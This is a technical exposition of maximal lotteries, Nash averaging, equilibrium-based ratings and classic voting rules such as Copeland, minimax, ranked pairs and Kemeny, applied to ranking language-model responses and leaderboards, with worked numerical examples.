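*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras, who proposed them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who proposed them independently and studied them in more detail in 1984. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) lists later rediscoveries in political science (1992), economics (1993), mathematics (1995) and computer science (2010). The economists were Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton, who named the set of items with positive weight the bipartisan set because the game can be read as a contest between two political parties, each choosing a platform.

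Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, introduced another name, the von Neumann winner. They study a learner that repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Earlier work on this problem usually assumed that a Condorcet winner exists, an assumption they consider unrealistic. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, used the same game to compare AI agents and called the method "Nash averaging". Lanctot and colleagues later included maximal lotteries among the voting rules they proposed for that purpose.

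These versions don't all use the same payoffs. Kreweras and Laffond's group replaced each margin with its sign, so a player wins or loses 1 whatever the size of the majority. Balduzzi and colleagues use the log-odds, ln(P(i,j)/P(j,i)). Fishburn's definition allows many such transformations. The choice makes some difference in the four-response example:

| Payoff | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
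| Sign of the margin | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.453 | 0.331 | 0.217 | 0 |

The margin and log-odds versions are close because the three margins in the cycle are moderate. Log-odds become infinite when one item wins every comparison with another, which often happens when each pair has only a few judgements. An analyst then has to adjust the shares before solving the game. Margins need no adjustment, and the rest of this discussion uses them unless otherwise stated.

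### Solving the four-response example

D loses to every other response, so a reasonable first guess is that it gets no weight. Let a, b and c be the weights of A, B and C. A lottery's average payoff against itself is always zero, and this payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs against A, B and C. Since a maximal lottery can't have a negative payoff against any of them, all three must be exactly zero if all three responses have positive weight:

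- Against A: −0.20b + 0.30c = 0, so b and c are in the ratio 3 to 2.
- Against B: 0.20a − 0.40c = 0, so a and c are in the ratio 4 to 2.
- Against C: −0.30a + 0.40b = 0, which agrees with the other two.

The weights are therefore 4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C. In any cycle of three, each item's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A has the largest weight because the margin between B and C, 0.40, is the largest of the three.

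If the opponent names D, the last response to check, the lottery's average payoff is 4/9 × 0.10 + 3/9 × 0.90 + 2/9 × 0.20 = 0.389. D's average payoff against the lottery is therefore −0.389, so D would win about 31% of its comparisons. The lottery meets the condition against all four responses, so it is maximal.

An item's equilibrium payoff is its average margin against a maximal lottery. A, B and C all have an equilibrium payoff of zero, although their weights differ. A's weight is large because a lottery with much less of A would give the opponent a profitable choice, not because A does better than B or C against the lottery. This makes it harder to turn the weights into a ranking.

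### When one item beats all the others

If an item i beats every other item, it is the Condorcet winner and gets all the weight. Always naming i never earns less than zero, so it is a maximal lottery. Any lottery that sometimes names another item earns zero against an opponent who always names i when it also names i, and loses otherwise. Its payoff against that opponent is therefore negative, so it is not maximal.

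An item that wins 51% of its comparisons with each opponent gets the same weight as one that wins 99%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the contrast with Borda using five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third, and two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red wins under Borda, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, but the maximal lottery always picks blue, the first choice of three of the five people.

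They regard red's win under Borda as a defect because a majority ranks blue first. That is persuasive if the aim is to follow the majority. But two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so it could also be reasonable to use Borda, which tends to favour widely acceptable options.

On real leaderboards, the equilibrium may well consist of one model. The maximal lottery that Khalaf and colleagues computed from public LMArena votes put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even where there are cycles, few items tend to have positive weight. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations of elections with up to 30 candidates in which, on average, fewer than four had positive weight. These simulations assume particular distributions of voters' preferences, so they are only a rough guide to judgements of language models.

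### Computing the equilibrium for larger matrices

Solving equations by hand requires guessing which items have positive weight. A linear program avoids the guess. It looks for the numbers p(1), …, p(n) and v that

- maximise v
- subject to: sum over i of p(i) × M(i,j) ≥ v for every item j
- with every p(i) ≥ 0 and all the p(i) adding up to 1.

Here v is the lottery's worst average payoff against any item. The largest possible v is zero, so any other result from the solver (beyond rounding error) points to a mistake in the matrix, such as two margins for the same pair that don't cancel. With n items there are only n + 1 unknowns, and the solving time grows polynomially with n, so a leaderboard of several hundred models is easy to handle. Khalaf and colleagues also add linear constraints to the linear program, such as a cap on the lottery's average cost per million tokens. With a cap, the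 best v may be below zero, since the cheaper models may be unable to match the expensive ones.

Iterative methods start from a simple lottery and improve it. One of the simplest is multiplicative weights:

1. Give every item the same weight, 1/n.
2. Compute each item's average margin against the current weights, g(i) = sum over j of M(i,j) × p(j).
3. Multiply each item's weight by e^(η × g(i)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
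4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return the average of the weights used in all rounds.

In the example, the first round's average margins are 0.275 for B, 0.025 for C, 0 for A and −0.300 for D. This is the Borda order, because all opponents are equally common at the start. With η = 0.1, the weights after one round are 0.257 for B, 0.251 for C, 0.250 for A and 0.243 for D. D's weight shrinks steadily in later rounds. As B becomes more common, A's average margin improves because A beats B. As A then becomes more common, C's margin improves because C beats A, and the weights continue to cycle.

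This is why step 4 averages over all the rounds. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) notes that such methods converge on average, while the latest weights may keep oscillating around the equilibrium. The standard error bound limits the exploitability of the average weights, meaning the largest margin by which any item beats them. After T rounds with step size η = √(2 ln n ÷ T), the exploitability is at most √(2 ln n ÷ T). This bound falls as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 through this bound takes about 28,000 rounds with 4 items and 92,000 with 100. Each round takes little computation, but for a matrix of this size the linear program is usually better. Iterative methods are more useful when there are too many possible items to list, such as all the texts a language model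 could write.

Another iterative method uses one judgement at a time and needs no preference matrix. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes an urn full of balls, each labelled with an item. In each round, a randomly chosen judge draws two balls, says which item is better and relabels the losing ball with the winner. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random item, because otherwise all but one item would eventually disappear for good. On average, a round changes an item's share of the balls in proportion to that share times the item's average margin against the balls in the urn, which is the same kind of change as in step 3 above.

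Brandl and Brandt prove that with enough balls, the long-run distribution of winners comes close to a maximal lottery, and that it comes closer as random relabelling becomes rarer. The judges can change their minds or be replaced along the way. However, the process may need a very large number of balls and rounds, and the paper gives tractable bounds on the number of balls only for cases with a Condorcet winner.

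Dudík and colleagues also work from single comparisons. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), one of their algorithms runs two independent copies of a learning method against each other.

A lottery over a few items can approximate an equilibrium. Earlier proofs drew repeatedly from an equilibrium and showed that the sample is nearly an equilibrium itself, but the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of items. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* shows that, for matrices that come from voters' rankings, the number of items needed depends only on the accuracy required.

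### When there is more than one equilibrium

The four-response example has only one maximal lottery. D must have zero weight, because its payoff against the lottery found above is negative and no other response has a positive payoff to offset this. The three equations then determine the remaining weights.

A matrix can have several maximal lotteries, but this requires exact coincidences among the margins. Brandl and Brandt cite a theorem of Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton that the maximal lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between two items. The theorem requires only that the margins be odd whole numbers after multiplication by a common factor, so it also covers datasets in which different people judge different pairs, as long as each pair has an odd number of judgements and no ties.

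Many datasets of language-model judgements fail this test because they contain ties, an even number of verdicts per pair or pairs that were never compared. Margins of exactly zero are common when each pair has few judgements, and several equilibria may then exist. If there are only two items and their margin is zero, every lottery over them is maximal. Adding an exact copy of C to the four responses lets C and its copy split C's weight of 2/9 in any proportion.

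A linear-program solver returns one of these lotteries, and a different solver may return another. Balduzzi and colleagues remove the ambiguity by choosing the maximal lottery with the greatest entropy. The entropy of a lottery is the sum over i of −p(i) × ln p(i), and it is largest when the weights are as even as possible. This choice is unique. Any mixture of two maximal lotteries is also maximal, since the conditions are linear, and a mixture of two different lotteries has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If two maximal lotteries tied for the greatest entropy, a mixture of them would therefore have even more, which is impossible. With two copies of C, this rule gives each copy 1/9.

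Finding this maximum-entropy lottery takes an extra optimisation step. In their main experiment, on agents that play Atari games, Balduzzi and colleagues used whatever equilibrium a linear-program solver found, and said only that it should be possible to compute the maximum-entropy one. Anyone comparing published equilibrium weights should check which procedure produced them.

### How small changes in the data move the weights

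The weights can be unstable even when the equilibrium is unique. The table shows how the equilibrium of the four-response example changes as A's share against B falls from 0.60 and everything else stays the same.

| P(A,B) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.556 | 0.417 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

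As the share approaches 0.50 from above, A's weight rises towards 4/7, or about 0.57. Just below 0.50, B beats every other response, so it becomes the Condorcet winner and takes all the weight. The Borda order is B, C, A, D in every row, and B's Borda score only rises from 0.683 to 0.720.

A's weight rises as A does worse against B, until it drops to zero. C's weight is proportional to A's margin over B, so when that margin shrinks, C loses weight, and A and B share what it loses. An increase in an item's weight is therefore not evidence that judges have come to like it more.

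Sampling noise can easily produce changes of this size. With 50 independent judgements of A and B, the standard error of a share of 0.60 is √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50), or about 0.07, so the observed majority is 1.4 standard errors from a tie. If the true share is 0.60, about 6% of such samples will have a majority for B and about 4% will be exact ties. Even when A keeps its majority, the weights are imprecise. A share of 0.53, one standard error lower, gives C a weight of 0.08, and a share of 0.67, one standard error higher, gives it 0.33. About 100 judgements are needed to put a share of 0.60 two standard errors above a tie, and about 2,500 for a share of 0.52.

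This noise can also change the Borda order. If A's share against B rose above 0.65, A would overtake C. But the scores would change only slightly, and they would show that A and C were nearly level. The equilibrium weights don't show how close a result is, since the row for 0.49 looks like a decisive victory for B.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump, and give a three-agent example in which a small change moves one agent's weight from ½ to 0. The lottery's guarantee, however, changes gradually. They prove that if every payoff in the matrix is within ε of its true value, no item can beat the computed lottery by more than ε on average. Suppose the measured share of A over B is 0.51 and the true share is 0.49. The computed lottery gives A a weight of 0.556 when the correct weight is zero, yet the most successful opponent, B, beats this lottery by a margin of only 0.022,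 winning 51.1% of comparisons. This error is harmless if the purpose is to have a mix of responses that is hard to beat, but it matters a great deal if someone reads the weights as a measure of quality.

When A and B are exactly tied, every mixture of the two that gives A at most 4/7 is maximal. This includes the mixture on one side of the jump, which the weights approach as A's lead over B shrinks to zero, and the pure choice of B on the other side. The maximum-entropy rule gives A and B a weight of ½ each.

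Munos and colleagues appear to argue the opposite, that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a reward model. In their example, three kinds of people in nearly equal numbers produce a cycle in which each majority is about two to one. A tiny change in their proportions switches the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward, whereas the equilibrium weights all stay close to one third. The calculation is correct, but they chose a population in which the average win rates are almost tied and no majority is close to reversing. In the four-response example, the average win rates are well separated and a majority is close to reversing. A Bradley–Terry or Borda winner changes when two scores cross, and the equilibrium can jump when a majority reverses, so which method is more stable depends on the data.

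A change in the mix of prompts can have the same effect as noise. In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example with English and Spanish prompts, the equilibrium weights for models 1, 2 and 3 are 0.495, 0.010 and 0.495 if 49% of the prompts are English, but model 1 gets all the weight if 51% are English.

Their remedy is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst average payoff over a range of possible mixes. If any mix of the two languages is possible, the robust lottery for the toy example gives model 1 a weight of 2/3 and model 2 a weight of 1/3. It wins at least 40% of comparisons with any model in either language, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% against model 3 on Spanish prompts. On LMArena votes grouped by language, the robust lottery spread its weight over four models instead of one. The gap between its win rates on the votes used to compute it and on held-out votes was about 2%, compared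 with 6% for the ordinary maximal lottery. However, its win rate was modestly lower in the groups where the ordinary lottery already did best.

### Training a language model towards the equilibrium

A language model that samples its responses to a prompt is a lottery over responses, so a developer can try to train it to be a maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues call this Nash learning from human feedback. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a person prefers one response to another and so can represent cycles. They train the language model to write responses that beat an opponent's. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model from which training started. A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the equilibrium unique but also shifts it, so the target is only approximately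 a maximal lottery. In an idealised setting where the algorithm can adjust the probability of each response separately, they prove that the latest model converges to this target with an error that falls as 1/T, so developers need not store and average earlier models. They tested a neural-network version on summarising text, and the judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, preferred the best variant to a model trained on an ordinary reward model in about 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that their method is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models and they did not tune the settings extensively. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that this method and its variants approximate maximal lotteries, and they recommend it because it follows majorities, whereas ordinary reward-based training follows Borda.

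## From an equilibrium to a ranking

A maximal lottery gives each item a probability, and turning it into a ranking requires choosing a number to sort by. Published methods use different numbers, and "Nash score" could mean any of them. Lanctot and colleagues sort by equilibrium weight, while Balduzzi and colleagues sort by equilibrium payoff, which is an item's average result against the lottery. Lanctot and colleagues also propose iterative maximal lotteries, a method that puts every item with positive weight in the top level, removes those items, solves the game again for the rest, and repeats until no items are left.

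| Score | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weight | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Equilibrium payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.389 | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Level in iterative maximal lotteries | top | top | top | bottom | A, B and C tied, then D |

Of the three, the weights are the worst measure of quality, although only they produce a strict order here.

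### What the weights measure

A's weight is proportional to the margin between B and C, as in any cycle of three. Suppose B's share against C fell from 0.70 to 0.60. The weights would become 0.286 for A, 0.429 for B and 0.286 for C. A would drop from first place to a tie with C for second, even though no judgement involving A had changed.

The same thing happens with real votes. Lanctot and colleagues applied the iterative method to 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models, using differences in vote counts as margins. After the method removed the eleven strongest models, the next level was a cycle of three. GPT4All-13B-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes and lost to ChatGLM-6B by two votes, while RWKV beat ChatGLM by twenty. Although both of GPT4All's results were near-ties, it got a weight of 0.833 because of the twenty-vote margin between the other two, which got 0.083 each.

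An equilibrium can even give the same weight to the items with the highest and lowest average win rates. In one version of the example that Balduzzi and colleagues use to show how equilibria jump, player 1 beats player 2 in 80% of games, player 2 beats player 3 in 80%, and player 3 beats player 1 in 55%. The average win rates for players 1, 2 and 3 are 0.625, 0.500 and 0.375, but their equilibrium weights are 0.467, 0.067 and 0.467. An item's weight is how often to use it in a mixture that is hard to beat, not a measure of how good it is.

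### When one item beats all the others

When there is a Condorcet winner, it takes all the weight, so the weights can't rank the other items. The payoffs still can, but each item's payoff is just its margin against the winner. In the four-response example, B becomes the Condorcet winner if A's share against B falls from 0.60 to 0.49.

| Score | Ranking when P(A,B) = 0.60 | Ranking when P(A,B) = 0.49 |
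|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weight | A, B, C, D | B, then A, C and D tied |
| Equilibrium payoff | A, B and C tied, then D | B, A, C, D |
| Iterative maximal lotteries | A, B and C tied, then D | B, C, A, D |

With the lower share, the payoffs are 0 for B, −0.02 for A, −0.40 for C and −0.90 for D. A ranks above C because it nearly ties with B, although C beats A in 65% of judgements. The iterative method removes B and then puts C second, because C beats both A and D. Whenever the majorities contain no cycles or ties, each round has a Condorcet winner and the iterative method returns the order that agrees with every majority.

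Ranking items only by their results against the winner gives the right order if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, because an item that does better against the winner then does better against everyone, but it uses little of the data. On a leaderboard of 100 models with 20 judgements per pair, each payoff would rest on 20 judgements, compared with 1,980 for a Borda score. The payoffs can also jump, just as the weights do. When A's share against B moves from 0.51 to 0.49, C's payoff falls from 0 to −0.40 and D's falls from −0.44 to −0.90, even though the judgements involving C and D are unchanged.

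### What the levels show

The iterative method uses more of the matrix than either score alone, and it requires solving at most one linear program per item. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on AgentBench, a benchmark that scores 25 language models on eight tasks, such as operating a database and shopping on the web. The method sorted the models into 17 levels. The top six levels each contained one model, with GPT-4 first. It put text-davinci-002 above text-bison-001, although their overall benchmark scores were close (1.46 and 1.39). But with only eight tasks as voters, one task can turn a narrow majority into a tie, so a difference of one level is weak evidence that one model is better.

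An item in a higher level also doesn't necessarily beat every item below it. In the Arena cycle described above, ChatGLM-6B lost to three of the six models in lower levels. It was in the higher level because it was part of a lottery that no model could beat. Similarly, if D beat A with a share of 0.55 in the four-response example, D would still have a negative payoff against the lottery, and the levels would stay the same.

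To get a full order, Lanctot and colleagues sort items within a level by weight. They number the levels from 0 at the bottom and add each item's weight, which gives A 1.44, B 1.33, C 1.22 and D 1.00. This brings back the problem with weights, and the split of weight between tied items can be arbitrary. In their test on Atari video games, the learning agents A3C and Dueling DQN were exactly tied and beat every other remaining agent, so any split of the weight between them was an equilibrium. The reported split was 0.98 to 0.02 in favour of A3C. Adding results for a human player and a random agent changed it to 0.83 to 0.17 in favour of Dueling DQN. It would be safer to report the levels and leave ties in place.

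### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging because ordinary averages depend on what happens to be in the dataset. When agents compete against each other, the method scores each agent by its average log-odds against the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In one of their examples, three agents form a symmetric cycle and all have the same ordinary average. Adding a copy of one agent raises the ordinary average of the agent that beats it and lowers that of the agent that loses to it, but all the Nash averages stay at zero.

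They also adapted the method to agents that perform tasks. One player chooses an agent to get a high score, and the other chooses a task to keep the score low. An agent's Nash average is its average score on tasks drawn from the second player's equilibrium lottery. The scores below come from their paper, and the last column follows from solving the game.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Nash average |
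|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 85.06 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.00 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 85.06 |

The equilibrium puts a weight of 0.70 on task 1, 0.30 on task 3 and nothing on task 2. Suppose someone adds a slight variant of task 3, on which the agents score 77, 84 and 98. The ordinary averages become 83.75, 84.75 and 87.5, so the ranking reverses. The variant gets no weight in the equilibrium, so the Nash averages don't change. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can include every task they have without worrying about redundancy.

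Their main test compared 20 agents, one of them a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs, which the researchers took as a sign that the set of games favours what current programs do well. They may be right, but the tie is weak evidence, because the method ties every agent with positive weight for first, and an agent can get positive weight by being unusually good at a few games where the others do badly.

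### The objections of Lanctot and colleagues

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks, ignores most of the tasks, and gives results that depend heavily on which agents are included.

Scores need to be comparable across games because the task player favors tasks with low scores. With raw Atari scores, it would always choose Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000. Rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 avoids this, but the scale then depends on the best and worst agents in the dataset.

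Even after rescaling, the equilibrium for eight agents put weight on only 4 of the 54 games, and four agents tied for first. One of them was Rainbow, the Condorcet winner, which beat each of the other seven on a majority of games. When the researchers added the human player and the random agent, the equilibrium again put weight on four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. Rescaling may explain some of that change, since a new best or worst score stretches a game's scale. On AgentBench, 86.5% of the weight went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't first, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the ranking.

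Their most striking case is a test of seven prompts for summarising descriptions of invented tourist destinations. There were five tasks, each with three texts and three questions per text. A summary earned a point for each question that could be answered from it alone, minus a small penalty for length. The prompt that asked for simple words was the Condorcet winner. Nash averaging put all its weight on two of the five tasks and ranked this prompt last (the published ranking lists only six of the seven prompts).

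This shows that the two approaches can disagree widely, but not which was right. A prompt can win most tasks narrowly and do badly on the rest, and the scores here were close. The Condorcet criterion ignores the size of those wins and losses, while Nash averaging concentrates on the tasks where the strongest prompts are vulnerable. Five tasks are too few for either result to show reliably which prompt is best. Few developers expect their users to choose tasks adversarially, so most would probably not want Nash averaging as a default. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer a different mix of tasks.

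The objections are weaker when the data are pairwise judgements between items, because win rates are already on a common scale and there is no task player. Payoffs still depend on the set of items. Adding an item that beats every other item changes nearly all the payoffs, but adding one that can't beat the existing lottery leaves them unchanged, provided that the equilibrium is still unique.

### Prompts as players

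A game between models protects against copies of models but not copies of prompts. A prompt entered in a leaderboard a hundred times counts a hundred times in every margin. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the choice of prompt part of the game.

Their game has three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' responses, and the king receives a payoff between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's model. The prompt player receives the absolute value of the king's payoff, so it does well by choosing prompts that separate the two models. The rebel receives the negative of the king's payoff, unless it chooses the same model as the king, in which case it receives −1. Without this exception, the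 king and the rebel could settle on one model, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another.

A model's rating is the change in the king's average payoff if the king switched to that model while the other two players kept their equilibrium strategies. At an equilibrium, no switch can raise that payoff, so the highest possible rating is zero.

### Why maximum entropy stops working

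When there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy. Balduzzi and colleagues claim that adding copies of an item never changes the scores, but their proof shows only that splitting the item's weight among its copies gives an equilibrium, not that this equilibrium has the highest entropy. Suppose A and B tie, A beats C by a margin of 0.2 and D by 0.5, and B beats C by 0.4 and D by 0.2. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. Maximum entropy gives each a weight of ½, so C scores −0.30 and D scores −0.35. If someone adds a copy of B, A and the two copies get a third each. C now scores −0.33 and D scores −0.30, so their order reverses. The claim does hold when the original equilibrium is unique.

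With three players, ties are no longer the only difficulty. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and a mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy. Neither property is guaranteed in other games, including those with three players. For example, two drivers who meet on a road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. If they mix the two, each keeping left with a probability of 70%, they are not in equilibrium, because each would do better by always keeping left. So there may be no single maximum-entropy choice, and different equilibria may produce different ratings. Finding a Nash equilibrium can also take an impractical amount of computation.

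A common way to select an equilibrium is to start with every player choosing uniformly at random, then gradually make the players more responsive to their payoffs and follow the path to an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues point out that adding copies of an option changes the starting point. If a player has two options, A and B, each starts with a probability of ½. With nine extra copies of B, A starts at 1/11 and the copies of B together start at 10/11, so the path may lead to a different equilibrium.

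They solve this with a new measure, affinity entropy, which compares the payoffs of each pair of options and treats options with identical payoffs as one. In the example, maximizing it gives ½ to A and ½ to the copies together. They use it to select either a Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws all three players' choices from a joint distribution, and no player could gain on average by committing to one fixed choice in advance. These equilibria are easier to compute because mixtures of them are also coarse correlated equilibria. Ordinary maximum entropy fails for them too, because adding copies changes how it spreads the probability.

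### The test on Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues tested their ratings on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the responses of 17 models, judging each pair eight times on each prompt. On the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. Three models tied for first in the coarse correlated version, while Gemini 1.5 Pro alone was first in the Nash version.

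The researchers then added copies of existing prompts, mostly ones on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, the model had already dropped well down the Elo ranking, but both equilibrium rankings stayed the same with up to 500. Those rankings did change when the researchers used ordinary entropy to select the equilibria instead.

The stability under exact copies confirms that the method works as designed, since affinity entropy treats copies as one option. The agreement with Elo on the original prompts is more informative, because an equilibrium ranking could have been very different. Stability is not guaranteed for near-copies, although the researchers report that the rankings degrade gradually. The test is weak evidence of which model was best, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the winner, and Liu and colleagues warn that a judge may favour its own responses.

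They also note that the few prompts that separate the leading models have a large influence on the ratings. This is a milder form of the complaint about ignored tasks. Whether it matters depends on why prompts repeat. Copies should not count if someone is flooding a leaderboard to lower a rival's score. But if thousands of people need help with the same kind of email, the repetition reflects demand, and a method that discards it will undervalue models that write good emails. For this reason, Lanctot and colleagues, who treat tasks as voters, want evaluators to be able to weight some tasks more heavily.

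Liu and colleagues argue that averages also give developers the wrong incentives. In their simulation, each prompt tests a mixture of skills, and each new model is chosen for having the highest rating. Successive models specialised in the skill most common among the prompts when the rating was Elo, but improved across several skills when it was an equilibrium rating. The Elo result follows almost directly from the set-up, because improving the most commonly tested skill raises an average fastest. Real developers have goals besides one leaderboard, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

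### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid entropy altogether. They accept any game with any number of players, including games between two models and a prompt, and work with coarse correlated equilibria. For each option, they compute the deviation gain, which is the average amount a player would gain by committing to that option instead of following the mediator. At an equilibrium, no gain is above zero. The method then proceeds as follows:

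1. Find the joint distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Fix the gains that can't go any lower, and record them as the ratings of those options.
3. Repeat for the remaining options, keeping the recorded gains fixed, until every option has a rating.

Each round is a linear program. Several distributions may solve it, but they all give the same ratings. Marris and colleagues prove that adding copies of an option doesn't change the ratings, and that an option that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

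The earlier example with a tie between A and B shows how this method differs from maximum entropy. The method uses the mixture of A and B that minimizes the higher of C's and D's ratings. That mixture is 40% A and 60% B, which gives both C and D a rating of −0.32. Adding a copy of B changes nothing, because B and its copy share the 60%.

In the four-response example, the equilibrium is unique, so the deviation ratings equal the equilibrium payoffs, which are 0 for A, B and C and −0.389 for D. A developer who needs a strict order of the three responses in the cycle must use another rule.

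## Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny, and the properties that separate the rules

Equilibrium payoffs and deviation ratings leave A, B and C tied. Four rules from voting theory work directly on the pairwise majorities, and three of them put the tied responses in a strict order.

| Rule | What it uses | Result for the four responses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Number of items beaten | A 2, B 2, C 2, D 0 | A, B and C tied, then D |
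| Minimax | Largest margin of defeat | B 0.20, A 0.30, C 0.40, D 0.90 | B, A, C, D |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities, from largest to smallest | Skips A over B | B, C, A, D |
| Kemeny | Number of judgements contradicted | 43 of 120 | B, C, A, D |

### Copeland and minimax

Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951 that an item's score should be the number of other items it beats, with half a point for a tie. His rule looks at each pair once, so the computation grows with n² and is negligible even for a leaderboard of several hundred models. The rule ignores the size of each win, so B's 95% against D counts the same as A's 55%. Tied scores like those of A, B and C are common.

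Minimax ranks items by their worst defeat and takes as little computation as Copeland. In the example, B loses only to A, by a margin of 0.20. A's worst loss is 0.30, to C, and C's is 0.40, to B, so B ranks above A, and A above C. Minimax is better at choosing a winner than at ranking the rest, because it uses only one result per item. Its order for the example contradicts two majorities (A over B and C over A), although another order would contradict only one. If A's share against B fell to 0.49, the majorities would contain no cycle and would give the order B, C, A, D, but minimax would still put A above C. Minimax can also rank first an item that loses to all the others. If D lost to each of the other three with a share of 0.45, its worst margin of defeat would be 0.10, and D would win.

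### Ranked pairs

Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs rule, from 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the four responses:

1. Accept B over D (0.90), B over C (0.40) and C over A (0.30).
2. Skip A over B (0.20), because the accepted majorities already put B above C and C above A.
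3. Accept C over D (0.20) and A over D (0.10).

The accepted majorities give the order B, C, A, D. According to Lanctot and colleagues, the amount of computation grows with n³, so a leaderboard of 100 models, with 4,950 pairs, is still easy to rank. The rule needs a convention for ordering equal margins. In the example, the margins of A over B and C over D are both 0.20 and their order doesn't matter, but when two equal margins are in the same cycle, their order can change the ranking.

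### Kemeny

John Kemeny's 1959 rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. The twenty judges in the example make 120 pairwise judgements in total. The order B, C, A, D contradicts 43 of them, compared with 45 for A, B, C, D and 47 for C, A, B, D. It's often easier to add up the margins of the majorities that a ranking reverses. B, C, A, D reverses only the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 0.20.

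The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. A Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance from the judges' rankings. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

When a cycle of three is the only conflict, Kemeny and ranked pairs both reverse its smallest margin. They can differ when cycles overlap. Ranked pairs preserves margins one at a time, starting with the largest. Kemeny minimises the total margin reversed, so it may reverse one large margin to keep several small ones.

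Overlapping cycles also make Kemeny hard to compute. Reversing one majority may break several cycles at once, so a solver can't treat each cycle separately. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Checking every order is impractical beyond about a dozen items, since 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A better method builds the ranking from the top and stores the best order for each set of items already placed. It stores about a million orders for 20 items, and the number doubles with each extra item.

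Many real cases are easier. If every item in one group beats every item outside it, a Kemeny ranking puts the whole group first. A solver can therefore place D last in the example and search only the orderings of A, B and C. A leaderboard of 100 models may be manageable if its cycles involve only a few models each.

Kemeny's rule also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose the items have a true order and each judgement independently agrees with it with the same probability q > ½. A ranking that agrees with a judgements and contradicts b then has likelihood qᵃ(1 − q)ᵇ, which is highest when b is as small as possible. Peyton Young showed that the Kemeny ranking, which minimises b, is therefore the most likely true order under Condorcet's model of voting. The example gives only modest evidence for the best ranking. If q is 0.64, roughly the share of judgements that ranking agrees with, then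 the judgements are 3.2 times as likely under the order B, C, A, D as under A, B, C, D.

Assuming a single q is unrealistic. It makes B against D and A against D equally hard to judge, although the judges split 95 to 5 on the first pair and 55 to 45 on the second. The Bradley–Terry model lets difficulty vary between pairs, but it assumes the majorities contain no cycles. Neither model fits well if people disagree because their tastes differ, since then no true order exists.

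### Soft Condorcet Optimization

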